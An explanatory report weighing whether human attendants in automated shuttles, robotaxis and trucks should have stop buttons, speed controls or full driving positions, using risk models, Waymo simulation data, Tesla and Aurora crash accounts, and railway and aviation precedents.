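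Because *a* is very small, 1 − *a* is almost 1, and the controls lower the total risk when *a* is above about *f·c*/*d*. In this example, that threshold is 1 in 25,000 for full control and 1 in 150,000 for the stop control. Full control lowers the risk more than the stop control does only when *a* is above about 1 in 11,000. Between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 11,000, full control is better than no controls but worse than the stop control, so an operator that compared it only with no controls would wrongly choose full control.

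Other figures could reverse the ranking. On a route where most of the danger comes from vehicles approaching a stopped shuttle, as in Las Vegas, a stop control might prevent almost nothing. If *d* for the stop control were 0.01, the control would do slightly more harm than good even when *a* was 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also omits manual driving unrelated to an encounter. The Whitby shuttle, for example, was out of service when its attendant crashed it. An operator that installs driving controls has to add the risk of such trips to the total.

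### Rare failures and false alarms

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a similar method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer estimates how often each would miss a real failure and how often each would raise a false alarm, then combines those estimates with the benefits of right decisions, the losses from wrong ones, and the probability of a failure. The method resembles signal detection theory, which deals with telling a real signal from noise.

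In these terms, *a* is the likelihood of failure and *f* is the rate of false alarms. *d* is less than 1 because an attendant can miss the danger, or notice it and still fail to avoid it. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method is for choosing between a person and a machine. Here the machine is already driving, so the question is what an attendant adds.

Whether manual controls lower the total risk depends heavily on how often the system fails. In the invented example, an attendant with full control intervenes needlessly about 20 times for every crash prevented when *a* is 1 in 10,000, and about 200 times when it is 1 in 100,000, though the attendant is equally skilled in both cases. When the system rarely fails, nearly every intervention is a false alarm, so even a small chance of causing a crash each time adds up.

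Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, such as accepting several minor collisions to avoid one death. One way to allow for this is to weight each crash by its severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes such a method for road authorities. The method multiplies the probability of a crash in each scenario by the crash's consequences and by how often the scenario arises, then adds the results.

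Suppose the crashes the attendant prevents are ten times as bad as those the attendant causes, because the software would have hit pedestrians while the attendant's sudden stops only bruise passengers. The break-even point for full control then falls from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 250,000. If needless interventions instead send the shuttle into oncoming traffic, the break-even point rises.

Some recent work on automation risk leaves out the harm a person can do. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores how automated a system is on three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how hard it is for a human to override them, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. The overall score is the highest of the three, so making the system easier to override can lower the score but never raise it. This is reasonable for a measure of how far a failure can go unchecked, but none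 of the three dimensions covers a person who overrides a system that was working properly. An operator therefore could not use the score alone to decide whether to install a steering wheel.

### What happens as the software improves?

Better software lowers *a*, which leaves the attendant fewer crashes to prevent. It may also lower *d*, because attendants come to rely on the software and get less practice. The remaining failures may be harder for a person to handle, if engineers have already fixed the ones that were easy to foresee.

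A fall in *d* alone can change whether manual controls lower the total risk. In the invented example, at 1 in 10,000, full control no longer helps if *d* drops from 0.5 to 0.2. At 1 in 100,000, the stop control no longer helps if its *d* drops from 0.3 to 0.2.

But over-reliance can lower *f* too. The Oxfordshire bus drivers intervened less as they got used to the bus, and some of the interventions they stopped making were probably needless. If *d* and *f* both halve, the attendant prevents half as many crashes and causes half as many, so controls that helped before still help, though by less. In the extreme case, an attendant who never touches the controls has no effect on safety, but the operator still has to pay their wage.

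The worse outcome is an attendant who intervenes too late to prevent crashes but often enough to cause others. Lack of practice could produce this by lowering *d* and raising *c*. So even if manual controls made a pilot program safer in its first year, the operator can't assume they still do in its third.

### The same controls, used differently

An attendant with a steering wheel and pedals can still choose only to brake, so *d* and *c* depend on how attendants use their controls as well as on which controls they have.

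Suppose an operator trains attendants with full controls to brake first, and to steer only if braking will not be enough. If they follow this rule in four out of five needless interventions, and each kind of action carries the risk given earlier, *c* for full control falls from 0.02 to 0.0056. If they still prevent half the crashes, the net reduction at 1 in 10,000 rises from 3.0 to 4.4 crashes per 100,000 encounters, better than either result in the table. At 1 in 100,000, they roughly break even instead of adding 1.5 crashes.

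This is optimistic because it assumes that attendants can tell in a second or two whether braking will be enough. The Mountain View crash happened despite the driver's training. An operating rule can also lower *d*, as Keolis's rule against using manual mode in emergencies probably did.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly argues that the overseer of any automated system needs the power to affect the system or its consequences, and needs to know which action would reduce the risk.

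### Who should decide when time is short?

So far, *a*, *d*, *f* and *c* have been averages over many encounters. But an attendant who has ten seconds to move a stopped shuttle is in a different position from one who has half a second to avoid a cyclist, so the best arrangement may give authority to the attendant in some situations and to the software in others.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, worked this out mathematically for aircraft. If an engine fails while a plane is accelerating along the runway, the pilots must stop if the plane is below a set speed, called V1, and take off if it has reached V1, because there may no longer be enough runway to stop. The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and start to act.

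In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false, and the pilots may misjudge a real alert or hesitate over it, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. Inagaki compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot makes the decision with the expected loss when the computer does.

Inagaki found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide whether to abandon a takeoff. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. In between, it depends on the circumstances. In the original analysis, published in 2000, he notes that wrongly abandoned takeoffs lead to overrun accidents every year, so a pilot's needless intervention can also cause an accident.

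He also looked at whether better displays could let the pilot keep authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. A display that shows "go" or "abort" removes that step. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with authority shifting between pilot and computer.

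A shuttle could follow the same pattern. The attendant could be allowed to move the vehicle when it is stopped or crawling, while the software keeps control in the last second before a collision. This arrangement has two difficulties, though.

Inagaki's computer has an alert to act on. Giving software authority because time is short helps only if the software has detected the hazard. A silent failure produces no alert, so even a slow attendant may be better than no intervention.

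The other is mode confusion, which Inagaki warns can arise when authority depends on conditions that look alike. He also cites an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which a tracking task passed between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted performance.

People may not accept the arrangement either. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied how far people trusted automation that can take over decisions when time is short. They thought such automation was necessary for safety but said it was not obvious that people would accept it.

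### When the machine overrules the person

The software can also act as a check on the person. Inagaki and Sheridan compared a car that warns a driver who has failed to brake with one that brakes for them. A warning prevents the crash only if three things happen: the computer detects the danger, it detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two. With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7, the warning would prevent about 60 per cent of crashes and automatic braking about 86 per cent.

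The computer can also raise false alarms. A false warning annoys the driver, but hard braking for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more information before it acts. Waiting suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster vehicle is approaching from behind, which is close to what happened in Mountain View. The car can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that it takes more force to turn, or temporarily ignore the driver's steering. Ignoring the driver's steering prevents the most crashes when the computer is right, but when the computer is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change that the driver could still make with a stiffened wheel.

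A stiffened wheel could lower *c* for attendants without lowering *d* much. If Waymo's account of the Mountain View crash is right, resistance in the wheel might have made the driver hesitate. Letting the software ignore the attendant's steering is riskier, because the attendant most needs to take over when the software has misread the road, and it may then block the right manoeuvre.

In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a car that blocked a lane change, even though it prevented more crashes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people don't mind a machine doing what they failed to do, but dislike it stopping them from doing what they want.

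### How Waymo estimated what the driver prevented

Using the model with real figures requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Waymo tried to find out by simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's minivans drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles, up to September 2020, with nobody at the wheel.

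For each takeover, Waymo first simulated what its software would have done over the next few seconds if the operator had not stepped in. It ran the version of the software in use at the time, giving it the recorded sensor data and the minivan's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It then checked whether the simulated minivan overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.

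An overlap did not necessarily mean a crash, because the other person might have reacted. For example, the software might have slowed for a pedestrian when the operator, who saw that the pedestrian was not going to cross, kept driving at the same speed. The car behind had no reason to slow down, so its recorded path runs through the simulated minivan, but its driver would probably have braked if the minivan had slowed. For each overlap, Waymo therefore replaced the other person's recorded movements with those predicted by a model of how people react to an impending collision. If the simulation still produced a collision, Waymo estimated how severe it would have been.

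The result was 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. None was severe enough for Waymo to expect life-threatening injuries, and some were trivial, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary minivan. In 27 of the simulated cases, the operator had prevented the contact. In the other two, a real collision occurred, but the simulation suggested it would have been somewhat worse if the operator had not taken over.

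These counts allow a very rough estimate of *d*. Excluding one real contact that happened with nobody at the wheel leaves 46 contacts, of which the operators prevented 27, or 59 per cent. This assumes that the system would have had all the real contacts anyway. In 13 of the 17 contacts that operators neither prevented nor softened, another vehicle hit the minivan from behind, which a driver can often do little about.

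The same cases suggest why *d* differs between a full driving position and a stop control. In one simulation, a driver came the wrong way down the minivan's lane at night. The software stopped the minivan, but the other car still hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h), so a stop button would not have helped. In four other simulations, a car tried to pass on the right as the minivan turned right across its path. An operator with only a stop control might have prevented those collisions.

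Attendants would probably do worse than 59 per cent. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, banned them from using phones and monitored them for drowsiness. The operators also sat in the driving seat and had no passengers to look after. Schwall and colleagues warn that the operators' performance does not predict how other drivers would do.

The data provide little information about *f* and *c*. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, but most of them had nothing to do with safety, so that figure does not measure how often a worried operator intervened needlessly. Schwall and colleagues also do not separately count collisions that a takeover caused. The Mountain View crash, which happened the previous year in a different city, may be one, but TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* points out that Waymo published no data to support its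 simulation of that crash.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Waymo's model gave each road user a single response to a given situation. Real people's responses vary, and a driver who is distracted for half a second may hit a car that another driver would have avoided. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated crashes might not have happened on the road, and that some takeovers might have prevented a crash even though the simulation showed no contact.

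The choice of driver model can determine a simulation's result. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which the car in front brakes and a modelled driver behind has to respond. A widely used driver model on its default settings produced no collisions, because the modelled driver kept very large gaps. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive across 700 scenarios and measured how close the cars came and whether they collided.

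If Waymo's modelled drivers were too careful, they would avoid crashes in simulation that the operator had prevented in reality. Those takeovers would then look needless, making the operator seem less useful than they really were. Modelling the drivers as too careless would have the opposite effect.

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo tested some of the assumptions behind its simulations on a closed course and compared the estimated collision rates with those of human drivers. But *XMind* (2026), which covers language models in automated driving, notes that it is still hard to predict what would happen if the vehicle acted differently.

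### Counting crashes instead of simulating them

Waymo's figures for 2019 come from software it has since replaced. The company can now record what its cars do without a driver instead of simulating it. By the end of 2025 they had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, more than 2,600 times the driverless distance in the 2020 paper. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin in which Waymo's system was verifiably driving. The crashes and the miles cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a crash rate.

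If the periods match, such records can show how often a car crashes when nobody aboard can intervene, which is a per-mile version of *a*, but not how many of those crashes an attendant would have prevented or how many others the attendant would have caused. Records from cars with safety drivers can't show how often the cars would crash without intervention, because nobody can observe what the software would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

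The most direct test would be to run the same shuttles on the same routes, some with driving controls for the attendant and some without, but a typical pilot is far too small for this. The Las Vegas shuttle ran for 1,515 hours. If we guess that it had 20 encounters an hour, that makes about 30,000 encounters. With the invented figures for full control, needless interventions would cause 0.6 crashes on average over that period. There would be a 55 per cent chance of no such crashes during the pilot, even if the software were so good that the controls did more harm than good.

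## Is a stop button enough?

A stop button is cheap, needs little training and works well when the software misses an obstacle ahead. But an operator that gives the attendant nothing else assumes that the vehicle will always be safer stopped and that the people aboard can withstand the braking.

### When stopping does harm

The Las Vegas shuttle stopped as designed and then could not get out of a reversing truck's way. A shuttle that stops in a live traffic lane can also be hit, and at higher speed. At 50 km/h, a driver who is slow to react may need about 70 metres to stop. That driver will usually see a stationary shuttle in time on a straight street, but may have much less room if the attendant has stopped it just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill.

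A rail crossing is worse, because a train cannot swerve. At 100 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs nearly 400 metres to stop, and without braking it covers that distance in 14 seconds. A shuttle stranded on the tracks might have to move 10 metres to clear them, which takes about seven seconds at 5 km/h. An attendant who could drive it forward slowly might get it clear in time, but one with only a stop button would have to get the passengers out.

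Stopping can also hurt the people inside. On 20 February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle braked suddenly in Columbus, Ohio, with two passengers and a human operator aboard. It had just pulled away from a stop, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). A 44-year-old woman fell from her seat and sought medical attention.

The shuttle was travelling at only 7.1 mph (11 km/h). Smart Columbus (2020), the city's transport technology programme, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. WOSU's *Investigation Blames Steering 'Deviation' For Linden LEAP Incident* (2020) compares the deviation to a steering wheel slipping in a car. EasyMile called the stop the safest response.

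*Officials Halt Self-Driving Buses* (FenderBender, 2020) reports that the operator had access to driving controls. The operator could hardly have used them in time, because a shuttle at that speed stops in about one second even when braking at a moderate 3 m/s².

Five days later NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020). In May it let them return on condition that EasyMile fit seat belts, add signs and announcements about sudden stops, and train operators to remind passengers to hold on. These measures gave the operator no extra control over the vehicle. They addressed the effects of sudden stops more than the causes. That was realistic, because Smart Columbus expected its own technical adjustments to reduce such stops but not eliminate them.

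A stop button is also more useful if everyone aboard wears a seat belt, because the shuttle can then brake harder. At 25 km/h it needs 8 metres to stop at 3 m/s² but only 4 metres at 6 m/s², a rate that would throw standing passengers to the floor. If a bus carries standing passengers, its designer has to limit the braking or accept that some will fall.

### What each control can and cannot do

Each option between a stop button and a driving seat deals with some of these hazards. Designers can combine these options, and would normally keep a stop control in all of them.

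| Control | What it deals with | What it leaves unsolved | Likely harm from a mistaken or accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | An obstacle ahead that the software has missed | A vehicle standing in a dangerous place | A fall aboard, or a collision from behind |
| Speed or departure | Approaching a junction too fast, or waiting for no reason | Anything that requires leaving the planned path | Setting off towards someone |
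| Approval of a path | A parked van or a closed lane | Failed sensors, or a hazard seconds away | A move that breaks a traffic rule |
| Manual mode with collision avoidance on | Most slow moves off the planned path | Failed sensors, or an obstacle that isn't really there | A low-speed scrape |
| Full driving position | All of the above, and moving aside at speed | A hazard the driver has not noticed | A crash at speed |

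Some stop controls halt the vehicle on the spot, while others tell the software to find somewhere to pull over. Pulling over is usually better on a busy road, but not always. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the safety researcher Phil Koopman, describes a robotaxi run by Cruise that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, misdiagnosed the crash, and began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Someone aboard would probably have felt the impact and heard people shouting. A button that stopped the car where it was could have limited the injuries, but a request to pull over would not have helped because the car was already pulling over.

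The button also has to be within reach. An attendant who is helping with a ramp at one end of a shuttle may need two seconds to get to a button at the other end, and at 25 km/h the shuttle covers 14 metres in that time. A wireless button on a belt solves this, but the attendant can press it by accident when leaning against a handrail. A hinged cover prevents that, but it also makes the button slower to press on purpose.

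An attendant may also hesitate to press a button that makes the vehicle hard to restart, as the emergency stops in Las Vegas and Tokyo did. A second button that brakes gently, and that the attendant can cancel, would let them act on a mild suspicion that something is wrong.

**Speed or departure.** An attendant who can slow the vehicle can approach a school gate at walking pace without stopping in the road. One who can hold it at a stop can wait for a late passenger or a child chasing a ball. Letting the attendant set it moving again is riskier, as the GO button in Tokyo showed, because an accidental "go" can send the vehicle towards somebody, while an accidental "stop" usually causes a delay. To reduce that risk, the vehicle could creep forward only while the attendant holds down a button and stop when they let go, like the parking feature operated from a key fob.

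With **path approval**, the software proposes a route around an obstacle such as a parked van, the attendant checks the road and approves the route, and the software steers. The attendant doesn't need fine control of the vehicle, a skill they may have lost through lack of practice, and returning to automation is easy because the system never stopped driving. However, this method is too slow for an emergency and useless if the sensors have failed.

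The person can also approve the wrong action. In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, according to Koopman. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

A reader's comment on Koopman's essay proposes letting the human override the vehicle's rules for comfortable driving, but not its ability to brake for an obstacle. This limit would protect a pedestrian whom the approver missed but the sensors detected. It would help less at a red light, because the junction may be clear when the vehicle sets off. A vehicle may also fail to brake for something it has detected. Koopman mentions a Cruise vehicle that hit a city bus because its software gave camera data priority over what its lidar had detected.

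In manual mode with collision avoidance on, the attendant steers and the software brakes if the vehicle is about to hit something. This might have helped in Whitby, where switching to manual mode turned off the hazard protections, but it is hard to be sure without knowing why the shuttle left the road.

The software's safety margin has to shrink at low speed, or the attendant won't be able to get past obstacles. A shuttle programmed to keep 3 metres of clearance, as Navya's was, cannot pass a van on an ordinary street. At 5 km/h, a shuttle braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 30 centimetres, so a margin of half a metre would be enough if the software reacts almost at once.

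Sometimes the obstacle protection keeps the vehicle from moving because of a cloud of steam or a clump of weeds, and the attendant needs a way to switch the protection off. Limiting the vehicle to 5 km/h while the protection is off would keep the risk down, since an attendant who takes a second to react can still stop the vehicle within 2 metres at that speed.

Only a full driving position lets an attendant move the vehicle aside at normal traffic speeds. It also gives the attendant the most ways to make a mistake, as in Mountain View, and puts a steering wheel where a passenger might grab it.

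If the attendant can steer, the vehicle needs a safe way to return to automated driving. If the software resumes as soon as the attendant lets go, they may restart it by accident. If it waits for a command, the attendant may wrongly believe it has already resumed, leaving nobody driving. A cautious design would return control to the software only when the vehicle is stationary, the attendant has given a deliberate command, and the software has confirmed the vehicle's position and checked that the way is clear.

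Better software also reduces the need for some of these controls. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* gives a first-hand account of a Zoox robotaxi ride in San Francisco in which a portable sign blocked the car's lane. The car reversed about 100 feet (30 metres) to make room, changed lanes and continued. An experienced human would probably have changed lanes earlier, but an attendant would not have needed to intervene.

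### Aurora's observers

Another way to limit the attendant's authority is to let them drive only after the software has stopped the vehicle. Aurora's trucks in Texas worked roughly like this, although the company and the press described the arrangement very differently.

Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in April 2025. Less than three weeks later, it put an observer in the driving seat. Aurora's chief executive explained that the truck manufacturer PACCAR had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts" in its vehicles (Urmson 2025, *Updating Our Driverless Operations*). He said the observer would not operate the truck and the software would remain responsible for all the driving, including pulling over.

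Heavy Duty Trucking called the change a return to "a human driver behind the wheel". Tech.co's *Driverless Truck Company Aurora Adds Humans to Driver Seats* said the observer could "jump in if anything goes wrong".

A detail in Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* partly reconciles these accounts. Observers had already been riding in the back of the cab on trips likely to meet bad weather, which the software could not handle. The truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then switch to manual mode and finish the trip. So the person aboard could drive, but their job was to take over only after the truck had stopped.

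That doesn't explain why PACCAR cared which seat the observer was in. An observer in the back could climb forward and recover a parked truck just as well. Moving them to the driver's seat affects safety only if they might intervene while the truck is moving, which Aurora had ruled out. PACCAR declined to comment, but it may have wanted someone who could intervene as a last resort, whatever the official job description was, or it may have wanted the reassurance of an occupied driver's seat.

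This put the observer at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone. They sat behind the wheel of a heavy truck at motorway speed and had been told they were not responsible for it.

In July 2026, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks that run with nobody at the wheel and are built on a different manufacturer's vehicles. A roadside assistance worker may ride in the rear seat on some trips, but Aurora says this person "is not there to drive or to supervise the driving" (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Aurora also told Lockridge that the earlier observers could have sat in any seat, because they did not interact with the truck while it drove itself.

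Observers remain in parts of the industry, and in the plans of some of Aurora's partners. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* cites Morgan Stanley analysts who say that PACCAR and Volvo have not fully approved running without one. When a tyre bursts on a truck with nobody aboard, Aurora has to send someone to it, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*.

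### What Tesla's monitors did and did not prevent

Tesla tried several arrangements within fifteen months. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitors sat in the front passenger seat, where they could tell the car to stop but had no wheel or pedals. When Tesla added highways in September 2025, it moved monitors to the driver's seat for those trips. Whatever Tesla's reasons, the change made sense because a car that stops in a highway lane is in serious danger.

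In January 2026, Tesla began offering Austin rides without a safety monitor in a few cars mixed into the monitored fleet (Awan, 2026, *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin*). By August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

On 3 September Tesla put its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, into service there. By early October it had 169 Cybercabs authorised for commercial use in Texas, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. In California, every Tesla robotaxi still had a safety driver at the wheel, as regulators required.

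Tesla has to report certain crashes to NHTSA. It reported 17 in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, and Electrek found that every car had a monitor aboard. Most of the crashes happened at very low speeds, with an average of 5.9 mph (9.5 km/h) according to EVwire. The reports leave out any crashes that the monitors prevented, so we can't tell from them whether the monitors were worth having.

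A stop button has some limits. In March 2026, a Tesla was waiting to turn left, with an oncoming vehicle approaching, when the car behind moved forward and hit the Tesla. A stop button could not have helped, because the Tesla had already stopped. A steering wheel would have been little help either, because the way forward was not clear.

Two other crashes are more revealing, because in both a monitor had asked for help. In July 2025 a monitor requested support when the car would not move forward, and a remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h), according to Electrek (2026). In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver steered the car into a construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h).

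The monitor might have been able to stop the car, but probably had very little time. A car that accelerates from rest at 1.5 m/s² travels 4 metres and reaches 8 mph in about 2.4 seconds. This time is slightly shorter than the average takeover time, and the monitor would first have had to realise that the person they had called for help was making a mistake. Tesla did not say in its published accounts whether either monitor tried to stop the car.

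Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitors behind the wheel in both crashes. This conflicts with Awan's account, which places monitors in the passenger seat in July 2025. A monitor in the passenger seat had to ask for a remote driver because they could not easily drive the car themselves. A monitor behind the wheel could have driven around the problem, with a much better view of the fence.

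Crashes have continued without monitors. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) reports eight Cybercab crashes in about two months. This does not show that monitors had been preventing such crashes, because the fleet was growing quickly. Tesla claims 3.3 million autonomous miles for its whole robotaxi service, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026), but that figure includes its other cars, so it can't be used to calculate the Cybercab's crash rate.

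A monitor would probably have made little difference in at least one later crash. In September 2026 a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph (47 km/h), and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. The federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, mentions no monitor. At that speed a person with an average takeover time would need about 63 metres to stop, and few people can judge a pothole from that far away.

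### Is the helper better aboard or in a control room?

Koopman distinguishes remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers the vehicle and controls its speed, from remote assistance, in which the person gives advice but the automated driving system still controls the vehicle. Aurora uses remote assistance. Its command centre can offer suggestions, but the truck's software always has full control.

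By July 2026, remote drivers had been in control in 3 of the 22 crashes that Tesla had reported, according to Electrek. That is worrying because they presumably drove only a tiny part of the total distance, so their crash rate per mile was probably much higher than the software's. But they also took over where the software was stuck, and three crashes are too few for a firm comparison. In November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash data.

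Companies argue that during remote assistance the software is driving and so remains responsible for safety. Koopman thinks what matters is whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, and the Waymo red light incident suggests that it can. He would hold the manufacturer responsible for bad advice that its software accepts. When the software cannot cope, he wants it to hand over completely to a qualified human driver. He expects that remote driving will often be impractical, and says the driver must then be in the vehicle.

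Koopman's case is strongest when things happen fast. Someone aboard can hear a shout, feel a wheel mount the kerb, and press a button that does not depend on a mobile network. A remote worker may need time to understand an unfamiliar scene, and with every half-second of network delay the vehicle travels another 3.5 metres at 25 km/h, or nearly 15 metres at 105 km/h.

When the vehicle has already stopped, delay matters much less, and remote staff have some advantages. Cameras can show them every side of the vehicle at once, while an attendant among standing passengers may be unable to see out of the back. Remote staff also get more practice. If each vehicle needs help once a day, a remote worker who covers twenty vehicles handles twenty problems a day, while an attendant handles one. That practice would help with the fading skills that Bainbridge described, and sharing the worker spreads one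 wage over twenty vehicles.

The attendant probably knows the route better than staff in a control room would. Someone who rides it every day knows that the bakery's van always leaves by nine, or that water collects under the bridge. A control room could keep notes on each route, but the attendant can also get out to move a traffic cone, look under the vehicle, or ask a police officer what a hand signal means.

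Sharing remote staff works only while vehicles need help at different times. If a flooded road or a power cut stops ten shuttles at once, and one worker needs five minutes for each, the last shuttle waits 45 minutes. That wait is tolerable in a lay-by. On a rail crossing, or where the network has also failed, only the attendant aboard could move the shuttle in time, if the operator has given them a way to do it.

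## How have railways and aircraft answered the same question?

Attendants have ridden on automatic trains since the 1980s, and pilots have supervised autopilots for much longer. Railways and airlines both let the attendant or pilot take over, but they restrict how and when. Their accident reports record what happened when someone took over.

### What "driving" means on an automatic train

An international standard sorts urban railways into grades of automation. At Grade 0 a driver goes by sight, as on a tram.

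| Grade | What the person aboard does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives the train, while signalling equipment can enforce speed limits and red signals | Many older metro lines |
| 2 | Sits at the controls, watches the track and usually starts the train, which drives itself to the next station | Washington Metro |
| 3 | Looks after passengers anywhere on the train, and can drive it if needed | Docklands Light Railway, London |
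| 4 | Nothing, because the train needs no staff aboard | Honolulu Skyline |

A Grade 2 operator works much like a safety driver. A Grade 3 attendant is the closest railway equivalent of a shuttle attendant who can drive.

But driving a train involves less than driving a shuttle. The rails steer the train, and a control centre sets the points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. The attendant decides only how fast to go and when to set off or stop. Grade 3 is therefore a good precedent for giving shuttle attendants control of speed and departure, but a weaker one for giving them a steering wheel.

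### The Docklands Light Railway

Trains on the Docklands Light Railway in east London normally run without drivers, at up to 80 km/h. The attendants help passengers and check tickets. To drive the train, they open a desk containing the controls at the front of the passenger compartment, according to *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

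In ordinary manual driving, the train's automatic protection stays on and applies the emergency brakes if the attendant goes too fast or sets off before the route is ready. If the signalling fails completely, the train loses most of that protection. The attendant can then drive only in "emergency shunt" mode, at no more than 20 km/h, and only after a controller has authorised the move.

On 10 March 2009, repeated signalling faults were stopping trains near West India Quay station. A controller had told one attendant to ride at the desk at the front of his train until further notice, so he was already there when it stopped just after 10 am with 80 passengers aboard. The controller told him to switch to emergency shunt mode and check the points as he drove into the station.

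The points moved just as the attendant set off. A white arrow beside the track went out, and the red bar that should have replaced it stayed dark because its lamp had a corroded pin. He noticed neither the dark signal nor the position of the points. About 30 seconds after he set off, the train derailed at roughly 10 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

He had driven in this mode about once a day for a year, more practice than many shuttle attendants would get, and his training had taught him to treat a dark signal as red. He still made the mistake, and other people had made it more dangerous. The controller had not locked the points in place, and nobody had officially told the control room that a software change eight days earlier let the points move by themselves. RAIB also found that the railway's training and testing on driving over points were inadequate.

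The Whitby shuttle also lost its hazard protections in manual mode, but a DLR train running without such protections cannot exceed 20 km/h. That limit probably kept the consequences small on the DLR.

The DLR had known for years that this kind of driving was risky. In April 1991 a train in emergency shunt mode and a train in automatic mode collided at the same junction. The inquiry recommended that the railway reduce its need for emergency shunt driving. That means fixing the equipment so that attendants have to step in less often, which also gives them less practice.

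### What could the operator at Fort Totten see?

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train in automatic mode ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The crash killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

Equipment along the track detects which sections are occupied and sends each train a speed command. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), one section had failed to detect almost every train for five days. The train in front was moving slowly because of congestion and stopped entirely inside that section, where the system could not detect it.

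The train behind had also stopped. Its operator announced that another train was ahead, although a curve hid it from her. About 17 seconds after her train stopped, the system commanded it to go at 55 mph (89 km/h), and it accelerated.

| Point on the approach | What the operator could see or do |
|---|---|
| 1,180 feet (360 m) away | Part of the stationary train is visible |
| 470 feet (143 m) away | The whole rear of the train is visible, but emergency braking here would still lead to a collision at about 24 mph (39 km/h) |
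| 3 seconds later | Emergency braking would lead to a collision at about 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| Impact | The trains collide at about 49 mph (79 km/h) |

Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed. The NTSB concluded that once the stationary train was in full view, the operator did not have enough time to stop.

She might have been able to stop if she had reacted to the partial view. The NTSB's figures imply that the train needed roughly 180 metres to stop from 55 mph, so she had about seven seconds after the stationary train first appeared. In that time she would have had to work out that it was on her track and not moving, and that the system, which had just stopped her own train correctly, was now failing. She had qualified as a train operator only four months earlier, and everything the system had done that afternoon was what she would have expected.

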